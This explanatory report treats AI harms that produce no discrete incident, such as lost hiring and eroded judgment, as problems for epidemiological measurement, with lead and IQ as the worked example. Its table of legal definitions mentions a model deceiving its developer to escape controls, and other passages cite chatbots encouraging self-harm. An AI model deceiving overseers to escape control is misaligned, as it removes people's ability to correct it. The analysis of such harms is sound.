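# Detecting structural AI harms that never produce a discrete reportable incident

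## Harms that occur without a reportable incident

The public usually learns of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) through specific events. In one recorded case, a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down. The case has a time, a victim and a suspected cause, so someone could write it up and a database could list it. But if a firm that used to hire ten beginners a year hires only four after its experienced staff start using AI for routine work, there is no such event. The firm dismisses nobody, and the six people it would otherwise have hired have nothing to report because they never learn that those jobs might have existed.

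The advice about the dog is a discrete incident, meaning a bounded event with a time, a victim and a suspected cause, which people can report and count. The missing jobs, if AI is the reason, are a structural harm, which arises from how a technology changes a population, a market or an institution rather than from one identifiable failure. Lead, tobacco and polluted air did much of their damage without any event that a witness could have traced to them. Researchers established that damage by comparing groups, places and periods, and the same methods may work for AI.

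Lists of incidents are a poor substitute for such comparisons. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 reports from two public databases. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires the event to be sudden. Li and colleagues therefore warn that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear there. Their examples include the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, which can be measured only over months or years. The absence of such harms from a database is very weak evidence that none have occurred.

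### How a harm escapes reporting

There are at least three ways for a harm to go unreported, and each leaves a different gap for researchers to fill.

Sometimes an event is recorded, but nobody can determine its cause from the individual case. When a smoker dies of lung cancer, a doctor signs the certificate and a registry counts the death. But people who never smoked also get lung cancer, so the doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient would have stayed well without cigarettes. Governments counted deaths from the diseases that tobacco and air pollution can cause, but nobody could identify which of those deaths were due to the exposure. Most of the records that researchers needed already existed. Researchers still needed to compare people who had more contact with the suspected cause with people who had less.

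In other cases a measured quantity shifts without any event occurring. Lead exposure lowers a child's IQ, but the loss doesn't happen on a particular day or lead to a diagnosis. A better registry would not help, because there is no incident to record. The shift can be detected only if someone has measured the quantity in the same way in enough people with and without the exposure.

The hardest harms to see are events that fail to happen, such as a hire that is never made or a company that nobody founds because a dominant rival would crush it. The victim may be unidentifiable even in principle, since nobody can say which applicant would have got the job. The only evidence is a count below the baseline, which is the level an outcome has, or would have had, without the exposure. The baseline has to be estimated, and an error in it can hide a real harm or suggest one that never occurred.

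A single cause can do harm in all these ways at once. A firm that adopts AI may dismiss some staff, give the rest slightly smaller raises than it otherwise would have, and take on no trainees the next year. Dismissals are recorded, but a count of them would miss the smaller raises and the lost trainee places. It also would not establish that AI was the cause, because the records rarely settle why staff were dismissed.

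### Rates, comparisons and the unidentifiable victim

Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, has terms for this kind of problem. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, epidemiologists ask whether a population's exposure to a substance is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. Exposure means contact with the suspected cause, measured by amount, duration and kind. The outcome is the measured quantity that researchers suspect the exposure changes. Neither has to be medical, so hours of AI use can be an exposure and starting pay can be an outcome.

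In a hypothetical study, researchers follow 100,000 people with some exposure and 100,000 without it for a year and count new cases of a disease.

| Age | Exposed people | Cases among exposed (observed) | Unexposed people | Cases among unexposed | Cases expected among exposed | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 40,000 | 60 | 60,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 50 and over | 60,000 | 360 | 40,000 | 160 | 240 | 120 |
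| All | 100,000 | 420 | 100,000 | 220 | 280 | 140 |

A rate is the number of cases divided by the number of people, over a stated period. In the bottom row, the rate is 420 per 100,000 a year among the exposed and 220 among the unexposed. Relative risk is the exposed rate divided by the unexposed rate, here about 1.9.

The relative risk of 1.9 is too high because the exposed group is older, and in this example older people fall ill more often with or without the exposure. Age is a confounder, a factor that affects both exposure and outcome and so can produce a misleading association. Perhaps the exposure comes from old houses, where older people are more likely to live. Comparing people of similar age corrects for this. Among people under 50, the rates are 1.5 per 1,000 for the exposed and 1 per 1,000 for the unexposed. Among people 50 and over, they are 6 and 4 per 1,000. The relative risk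 is 1.5 in both age groups, and age accounts for the difference between that and 1.9.

The same correction gives the expected number of cases. If the exposed people had fallen ill at the same rate as unexposed people their age, there would have been 40 cases among the 40,000 younger people and 240 among the 60,000 older ones, or 280 in total. The observed number was 420, an excess of 140. A researcher who ignored age would have expected 220 cases and calculated an excess of 200.

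Chance alone would produce an excess of 140 or more in fewer than one in 100,000 such studies. If age is the only confounder, then, harm to the group is almost certain. About 280 of the 420 exposed patients who fell ill would have done so anyway, but nothing in any patient's file shows whether that patient was one of them. A reporting system that accepted only cases with a proven individual cause would therefore record none of the 420.

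Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, held that for one exposed person we can speak only of how far the exposure raised the risk. Schachtman Law's *Small Relative Risks and Causation (General & Specific)*, a lawyer's essay, quotes this view and disputes it. It argues that doctors use group results all the time to make predictions and choose treatments for individuals, and that the worry about individual cases largely disappears when the relative risk is above 20. At a relative risk of 20, the excess makes up 95% of the cases among the exposed, which supports the essay's argument. At 1.5 it makes up only a third, so a guess that the exposure caused a given case would be wrong more often than right.

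The exposure may have played a part in more than a third of the cases, because the 140 counts only the extra cases during the year. If the exposure brought forward an illness that would have come later in the same year, that case adds nothing to the excess. The number of such cases cannot be determined from these data.

The difference between a count and a rate matters for AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often people in the United States sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot responded badly, by encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. It estimates about 4 million such conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with a bad response, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with a bad response. The number of bad responses therefore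 rose by 1.6 million, or about two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Someone who watched only the rate would miss that increase, but the count alone would suggest that chatbots had become more dangerous to talk to.

These numbers are rough because Mengesha and colleagues extended OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots. Under their own model, the probability that exposure grew while harm per conversation fell is only 59%. Still, their estimate far exceeds the number of reports. For 2024, they found two matching cases in the AI Incident Database, one of the main public collections.

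### Three suspected harms from AI

Three suspected structural harms from AI recur in the literature.

Labor displacement occurs when AI takes over work that people did, so that some people lose jobs or pay, or never get hired. Epistemic degradation is a decline in people's judgment, the accuracy of their beliefs, or the variety and reliability of the sources they share. Concentration of power means that a few companies or governments gain control over markets, information or decisions that many parties used to share. This harm may be continuous, with no clear beginning or end and no single event to isolate.

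Harms similar to all three appear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It lists massive job losses in specific occupations, pollution of the information ecosystem and concentration of power among the large-scale risks that go beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system. Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, they rank these risks well above the catastrophic ones. But the list is based on history, chiefly the Industrial Revolution, rather than on measurements of what AI has done. The three harms also lack an established diagnosis like that for lung cancer, so someone has to decide what to count before anyone can compute a rate.

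### Where the idea of structural risk comes from

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the word "structural" to the discussion of AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short article for the legal and security website Lawfare. At the time, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that this division was based only on the last step in the chain of causes. Their historical example is the railroads of 1914. On one prominent but still contested interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European states into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization and so helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

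To test for a structural cause, they propose imagining a change in one agent's behavior, such as an engineer being more careful or a user being less malicious. If the risk would stay about the same, the cause lies in the structure of the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their examples include labor displacement, if AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital, and monopolistic markets, if AI favors big companies.

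The underlying idea is older. In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) called harm that no actor commits "structural violence", and defined violence in general as "the cause of the difference between the potential and the actual". A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century was perhaps unavoidable, so Galtung does not call it violence, but he does apply the term to the same death in 1969, given the medicine available by then. This definition is close to observed minus expected, with the "potential" as the baseline, and it has the same weakness, since the potential can be hard to determine. Galtung admits this difficulty for mental rather than physical harm, and falls back on whether most people agree about the value in question, a test that literacy passes and being a Christian does not.

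Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to add to accident and misuse, but it soon became a category of risk. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), divides catastrophic risks from AI at the most general level into accident, misuse and structural risks.

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) question this category in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, pointing out that any risk can be viewed structurally, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They say that a category of risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries. In a later comment, one of them went further and called the whole scheme a mostly unnecessary and confusing abstraction, arguing that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives,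 often all at once, and that it is unclear what "mostly" incentives would mean.

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI enters society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Kilian adds that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, a claim so broad that it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it. Kilian proposes scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises, which can suggest what to look for but cannot establish that a harm has happened.

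Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define structural risk more exactly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Dafoe. They call a risk structural if changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. They leave such risks out of the paper's scope, partly because each often needs its own approach.

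The objection applies to the label "structural", but not to a specific claim about one exposure and one outcome. "AI is changing the structure of the labor market" is compatible with almost any data, whereas "Firms that adopted AI early hired fewer beginners over the next two years than similar firms that did not" could turn out to be false, because it specifies an exposure, an outcome and a comparison. Whether a harm has structural causes is also a separate question from whether it produces a reportable event. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake, a decision Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace to pressure inside the company and from competitors. The causes were structural in their sense, yet the death was a discrete incident with a date and an investigation. A researcher can therefore study whether a harm produces a reportable event without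 settling whether its causes are structural.

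## What AI incident reporting can and cannot detect

The first step in looking for a suspected structural harm is to check whether an existing reporting system could register it. If one could, its records are an easy place to start, and finding nothing in them is informative. If none could, researchers have to measure the outcome another way. For example, if a firm hires four beginners a year instead of ten, it is unclear who would report the six missing hires or which definition of an incident would cover them.

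### What counts as an incident

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can send reports to, uses one of the broadest: an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which AI played a part. Under its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), an editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The editor leaves a case out if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Hazards and general concerns go into a separate category called "issues". The database gives the example of a news story about deepfakes and online relationships, which did not qualify as an incident because "We lack a specific example."

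The missing hires do not satisfy the editor's first question, because nobody can say whom the firm would have hired. The guide allows for harm to a "social system", and its latest version adds "epistemic integrity" to the interests an editor can tag as harmed, but it still requires a specific event or a traceable episode.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines incidents more loosely. In its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident can be an "event, circumstance or series of events", and the harms include breaches of labor rights and harm to communities, so a long decline in hiring might qualify. But the monitor uses only news coverage. A commercial service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and language models then pick out the groups that describe AI incidents or hazards.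 The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. A decline in hiring would therefore appear only if journalists reported it as news, and the OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of incidents.

Legal definitions of an incident are narrower because they create duties. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes the two main ones, from Article 3(49) of the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced "frontier" models.

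| Law and term | What qualifies | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Under Article 73, 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
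| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

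New York's amended RAISE Act adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The missing hires fall outside all of these laws. The firm's AI did not malfunction, and hiring fewer people does not breach a fundamental right, although using a hiring tool that discriminated by race might. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), California's "catastrophic risk" requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Lost wages are not property damage, however large the total, and they don't come from a single incident.

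### Tests on known cases

Gomez and colleagues tested such criteria by drawing up eight of their own for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, based on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance. They then applied them on paper to ten cases. Five led to full escalation, two to a lower-level alert and three to no action. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude.

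The criteria worked less well for harms that consist of many small events. In one case, thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, below the four required for escalation. The case escalated only because one criterion lets assessors treat incidents with a shared root cause as a single incident. Even then, the result depended on judgment, because the images taken together scored no higher than three in any one category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions.

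From this exercise and from their reading of the AI Act and SB 53, Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead to under-detection:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may see the theft but never learn what the thief did with them.
- The laws assess incidents one at a time, so harms that are serious only in total stay below the threshold.
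- Some thresholds are impractical. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether someone has infringed a fundamental right, while California's precise figures would miss a security breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users.
- The rules assume discrete events, and some harms are standing conditions.

A standing condition is a continuing harm with no clear beginning or end and no single event to isolate. Gomez and colleagues give the examples of psychological harm from conversations with chatbots and the gradual erosion of reliable information. Such a harm is present in many countries every day, so an alarm triggered by its presence would either sound constantly or never sound. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

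The main evidence cited for a standing condition is OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The figure counts people with symptoms, some of whom would have had them without ChatGPT. Because it comes with no baseline, nobody can tell from the figure alone how much harm the chatbot did.

The test is also limited because someone had already noticed all ten cases, nine of which have entries in the AI Incident Database, and because none of the ten involves lost jobs or market power. It therefore tests how criteria handle a harm after somebody has reported it, and the criteria could only do worse on harms that nobody reports.

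### Two searches for harm to workers

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for labor harms in data downloaded from two incident trackers on August 1, 2024. The OECD monitor listed 600 U.S. incidents since January 2023 that affected workers, with 6,744 news reports attached. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "unemployment" and read the matches. Only 57 incidents, or 8%, involved harm or risk to workers from AI in the workplace.

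Neither number measures how much AI has harmed workers. The OECD uses a single label, "workers", for both people who build AI and people it might replace. The monitor marked 35% of the incidents involving workers as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents. Arts and entertainment are probably overrepresented because the Hollywood strikes drew heavy coverage. In the AI Incident Database, the search terms varied greatly in precision. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were about labor, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

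Ledford sorted the risks in the 57 incidents under 11 labels, which include physical harm, overwork and racial inequity. Job loss is not among them, although separate labels for areas of policy cover termination and savings from automation. Ledford concluded that the trackers could not support policy on protecting workers, and suggested that epidemiology might offer a better framework.

Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms planning mass layoffs whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. The question is a checkbox on the notice they must file under the state's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, and firms that tick the box must name the technology. By May 2026 more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

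This is good evidence that AI rarely contributed to mass layoffs in New York during that year only if employers answered accurately, and they may not have. The legislature never amended the WARN Act to include the question, so employers may think it optional. They may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether a contributing cause is enough. A firm has little to gain from ticking the box and may fear bad publicity. The result is therefore compatible with no AI layoffs or with many, and distinguishing between them would require evidence that doesn't depend on employers' stated reasons, such as payroll records. Even accurate answers would miss firms that stop hiring beginners, because they file no notice when they do so.

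### Why a count is not a rate

Even a harm that does produce reports is hard to track by counting them. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If people use a system a million times a year, one use in 1,000 does harm, and 1% of harms reach a database, the database gains 10 reports that year. If it gains 20 the next year, the system may have become twice as dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have become twice as interested. These explanations call for different responses, but the count is the same for all three.

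Self-driving cars are a rare case where an AI incident database can be checked against better records. California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised the correlation to 0.20, which chance could explain.

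Abraham and colleagues also searched both series for abrupt changes in level. They found five in the state's records and three in the database, and two of these coincided. The database did not show the changes in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, which probably reflect the pandemic's effect on testing and the suspension of one operator, Cruise.

Some of the mismatch may arise because the database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, which Abraham and colleagues exclude only in a later part of their analysis. But a car crash is about the easiest AI harm to report, since it is visible, has a date and often makes the news. A database that tracks crashes this poorly is unlikely to track slower harms any better.

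The mileage records provide a denominator, a measure of the opportunities for harm, which most incident data lack. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the count reflects growth in driving rather than rising danger. The data are too sparse to establish that the cars became safer, because chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time. For deepfakes, they had no comparable measure, so they used the number of users who had starred the main deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, which is a crude guide to how many deepfakes people make.

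Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that almost every other use of AI has the same gap. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. In medicine there are several possible denominators. A hospital might record ten injuries to patients in a year in which its AI produced 100,000 outputs, doctors responded to 5,000 of its recommendations, and it was active during 1,000 patient visits. The injury rate would be 0.01% per output, 0.2% per recommendation or 1% per visit. All three are correct, but a hospital that reports the first will look much safer than one that reports the last. Even an agreed rate would not establish that AI caused the injuries. Santoro notes that this would require comparing care with AI to care without it.

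### Whether better reporting would help

Many of these faults have known remedies, such as collecting more reports and grouping them. Some experts want companies to report every incident, however minor, because harms that look trivial one by one can be severe in total. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this would burden companies and regulators, but grouping has a precedent in finance, where EU rules require firms to group computer failures that share a root cause.

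The AI Incident Database links similar cases as "variants", and it sometimes accepts harms to society as a whole. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result, and describes such entries as perhaps the hardest to analyze and compare. Long-running harms are also difficult to record as incidents. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and the database's editors could not say exactly when the harm began or ended, or whether each family should count as a separate incident.

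Grouping reports helps most with harms that people have reported but that are too small to matter individually. It helps somewhat when the cause of a recorded event cannot be determined from the individual case, because a cluster may suggest one. But there is no expected number of reports to compare a cluster with, so a hundred reports of depression among a chatbot's users could be more than usual or fewer.

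Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, go further and infer differences in risk from the reports themselves. Their method needs a database about one particular system, such as a vaccine or a lender's approval process, and it needs to know who the system's users are. It then compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative tendency to report

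Relative risk here compares a group's risk with the average user's, rather than with that of unexposed people. The tendency to report is the number of reports per actual harm, relative to the average. Suppose young men are 10% of users but file 17.5% of reports, which is 1.75 times their share of users. If their tendency to report is at most 1.25 times the average, their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4. If it could be twice the average, the same reports would be no evidence of extra risk. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence other than the reports.

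Dai and colleagues tried the method on US reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, looking for any group with more than twice its expected share of reports. Depending on the version of the test, the method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, which would have been between late February and late March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month regulators authorized the vaccine for ages 12 to 15. Both groups have a raised risk, and the method might have found it with less data than researchers originally used. However, Dai and colleagues already knew which illness to look for.

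Their second test used real mortgage applications but simulated complaints, because no complaints database existed. They varied who complained. In nearly all settings, the first group the method flagged had a higher risk of being refused despite healthy finances, averaging about 1.5 to 2 times the typical applicant's risk. In one setting, where applicants with worse finances complained more, the average was only 1.05 times.

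This method addresses the problem of events whose cause can't be identified in the individual case, because the pattern of reports can reveal that young men are at greater risk. But it doesn't subtract the cases that would have occurred anyway, so a group may stand out because it is already prone to an illness. It also compares users only with one another. If a system harmed every group equally, no group would be overrepresented and the method would detect nothing, however great the harm. The method can't be applied to the AI Incident Database, which catalogs accidents from many systems with no known population of users. For chatbots, the companies hold most of the information about who uses them.

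Both remedies depend on somebody noticing and reporting a harm, so neither is likely to reveal a change that involves no distinct event, such as a small loss of reasoning skill across a population. Only the employer might know about a hire that never happens. A bill before New York's legislature would require companies that are publicly traded or have more than 100 employees to report each year on how AI has affected their hiring, including the positions they have left unfilled. Those reports would at least come from people who could know, although they would be the same employers who have so far left the box blank.

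## Defining the harm and its baseline, with lead as the example

When nobody can report a harm, researchers have to measure the outcome themselves. They can choose the wrong outcome or the wrong baseline, and both mistakes occurred with lead. Doctors looked for illness when the more widespread damage was a small loss of intelligence, and scientists compared exposed people with others who were also exposed.

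### From a diagnosis to a measured loss

For much of the twentieth century, a child counted as having lead poisoning only if a doctor could see the signs. Strayhorn and Strayhorn (2012), in *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, note that symptoms such as abdominal pain, clumsiness and headaches typically become visible at 60 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood. Doctors also expected poisoned children to recover completely unless the lead had caused brain disease (Bellinger and Bellinger, 2006). A 1943 study contradicted this, but it began with children whom doctors had already diagnosed, so it would have missed a child who lost a few IQ points without ever feeling ill.

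The official US threshold started at the level of visible symptoms and has since fallen by 94%. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, list the steps:

| Official term | Threshold in micrograms per deciliter (year it took effect) |
|---|---|
| None listed | 60 (1960) |
| Undue or increased lead absorption | 40 (1970), then 30 (1975) |
| Elevated blood lead level | 30 (1978), then 25 (1985) |
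| Level of concern | 10 (1991) |
| Reference value | 5 (2012), then 3.5 (2021) |

The meaning of the threshold also changed. Today's value is the blood lead level that about 97.5% of US children aged one to five fall below, not the level at which harm begins. The CDC, the US public health agency that sets the value, states that nobody has identified a safe level.

Evidence of IQ loss did much to push the threshold down. According to Wigle and Lanphear (2005), in *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence of such loss at relatively low exposure came from *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), by the pediatrician Herbert Needleman and colleagues. A blood test mainly reflects recent exposure, but lead builds up in teeth over years, so Needleman's team collected baby teeth shed by first- and second-graders. None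 of the children had clinical signs of lead poisoning. From more than 2,000 children surveyed, the team compared 58 who had high lead levels in their dentine, the tissue under the enamel, with 100 who had low levels.

The high-lead children scored about 4.5 points lower on a standard IQ test. They also did worse on tests of attention and speech processing, and none of 39 other variables explained the differences. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, the two groups were similar in race, birth weight and parents' IQ, but teachers' ratings differed markedly on nine of 11 aspects of classroom behavior. When Needleman's team traced the children 11 years later, those with more lead had a much higher risk of reading disability and of dropping out of high school.

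Critics soon objected that the team had excluded many children, had not allowed properly for age, and had tested so many outcomes that some would differ by chance. In 1983 a panel convened by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the data neither supported nor refuted the claim, and the agency accepted the result only after the team had reanalyzed the data. Two psychologists later accused Needleman of scientific misconduct, but in 1992 a hearing board at the University of Pittsburgh found none.

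By then the case rested on far more than 158 children. In *Environmental lead and children's intelligence*, Pocock, Smith and Baghurst (1994) reviewed studies of lead in teeth covering 2,095 children and found a fairly consistent link between more lead and lower IQ.

### Seven cohorts and one curve

A study that measures lead and IQ only once can't establish which came first. A child who is developing slowly might put more things in its mouth and so swallow more lead. A cohort study, which follows people with different exposures over time and compares their outcomes, gives better evidence about the order.

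*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data from seven of the eight lead cohorts that had begun before 1995: Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Yugoslavia and Port Pirie in Australia. Lanphear and colleagues could not reach the eighth group, in Sydney. Of 1,581 eligible children, 1,333 had the necessary data.

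Researchers in each cohort had measured children's blood lead repeatedly from infancy and tested their IQ between about five and ten years of age. Blood lead peaked at a median of 18 micrograms, typically at about two and a half, and had fallen to a median of 9.7 by the IQ test. Lanphear and colleagues compared four measures of exposure: the peak, the early-childhood average, the lifetime average and the "concurrent" level, taken closest to the IQ test. They had decided in advance to use whichever predicted IQ best, and this was the concurrent level.

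Confounding was a serious problem. Children whose mothers had not completed twelfth grade had a median lead level of 12.0 and an average IQ of 90, compared with 5.5 and 106 for children whose mothers had studied beyond twelfth grade. Lead can't have caused all of that difference, because a mother's education affects a child's IQ in other ways. The final model therefore adjusts for the mother's education, her IQ, the child's birth weight, the study site, and a score for how much stimulation and emotional support the home provided. Six further factors, including smoking and drinking during pregnancy, changed the estimate by less than 5%.

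A straight line fitted the data poorly because IQ fell faster at low lead levels than at high ones. Lanphear and colleagues therefore used the natural logarithm (ln) of blood lead:

expected IQ = constant − 2.70 × ln(blood lead) + adjustments for the other factors

Before adjustment the coefficient was −4.66, so the other factors accounted for about 40% of the raw association. With the adjusted coefficient, a rise from one level to another costs 2.70 × ln(new level ÷ old level) IQ points:

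| Rise in blood lead | New ÷ old | ln | IQ points lost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 4.17 | 1.43 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| 10 to 20 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

IQ fell more as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter (3.9 points) than as it rose from 10 to 30. The calculation starts at 2.4 because only one child in 20 had less lead than that. The 3.9 points are therefore a loss compared with lightly exposed children, not children with no lead.

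### Objections and corrections

The psychologist Claire Ernhart contributed data from the Cleveland cohort but withdrew as an author because she disagreed with the paper's conclusions. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006), she argues that parents' intelligence and the quality of a home are hard to measure, so adjusting for them probably removes only part of the confounding.

Her sharpest criticism concerns the lowest exposures. Among the 103 children whose lead levels always measured below 7.5 micrograms, each extra microgram was associated with a loss of 2.94 IQ points, compared with 0.16 among the rest. But 69 of the 103 came from Rochester, where researchers had assessed the home when the child was two rather than at the age of the IQ test. In the larger group of 244 children who stayed below 10 micrograms, the association was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

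Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that adding the omitted factors left the estimate for the 103 children almost unchanged, at −2.99. They also said that leaving out Rochester changed the main coefficient by less than 3%. The original paper gives the coefficient without Rochester as −2.36, which would be a change of 13%, but it also gives the change as 2.6%, so −2.36 is probably a misprint for −2.63. This second reply concerns the full sample, so it doesn't establish that the steep loss at the lowest levels would remain without Rochester, when only 34 of the 103 children would be left.

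Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues corrected two mistakes in the Boston data in *Erratum* (2019). They had used the wrong IQ score and had added 1 where they should have subtracted it, which made some blood lead values 2 micrograms too high. The corrections barely changed the estimates, but they weakened the reason for choosing the concurrent level, because early-childhood lead now fitted the data equally well. The team kept the concurrent level because its estimate was more precise.

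Other researchers have since reanalyzed the data on these children. One group let several of the other factors have different effects in each city and still found an association among children whose lead never measured above 7 micrograms. Van Landingham and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*, are more skeptical about levels below 5. They argue that confounders at those levels may exceed or obscure the reported effect, but they also consider the data too limited for reliable predictions.

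The evidence for a loss across most of the measured range is strong, but the shape of the curve at the lowest exposures is less certain. Part of the evidence comes from animal experiments, in which researchers decide which animals receive lead, so family background can't confound the result. Bellinger and Bellinger consider the close match between those experiments and the human studies critical to concluding that lead was the cause.

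### What a five-point loss does to a population

Errors in individual IQ tests largely cancel out in a group average. With 1,000 children in each of two groups, chance alone would make the average scores differ by more than about 1.3 points only one time in 20. A five-point difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though some scientists dismissed a loss of that size as trivial because it is only slightly larger than the typical error in one person's test.

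The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained that a small shift in a whole population's average can matter because it often changes the number of people at the extremes by a large proportion. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean, and about 2.3% of people score lower. If everyone loses five points, the mean falls to 95, so 70 is only 1.67 standard deviations below it (25 ÷ 15), and about 4.8% of people score lower.

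In a population of one million children, that is about 25,000 more with scores below 70. All of them would otherwise have scored between 70 and 75, but nobody could identify which children they were. The share scoring above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1.0%.

This calculation assumes that everyone loses the same amount. If the loss fell mainly on children with average scores, fewer would drop below 70. A uniform loss of 3.9 points, which is what Lanphear and colleagues estimated, would raise the share below 70 to 4.1%.

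The total harm can be very large even when no single loss is noticeable. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (Ritter, 2026) cites an estimate that childhood exposure to leaded gasoline lowered the IQ of the living US population by a total of about 824 million points, or two to three points per person.

### When the comparison group is also exposed

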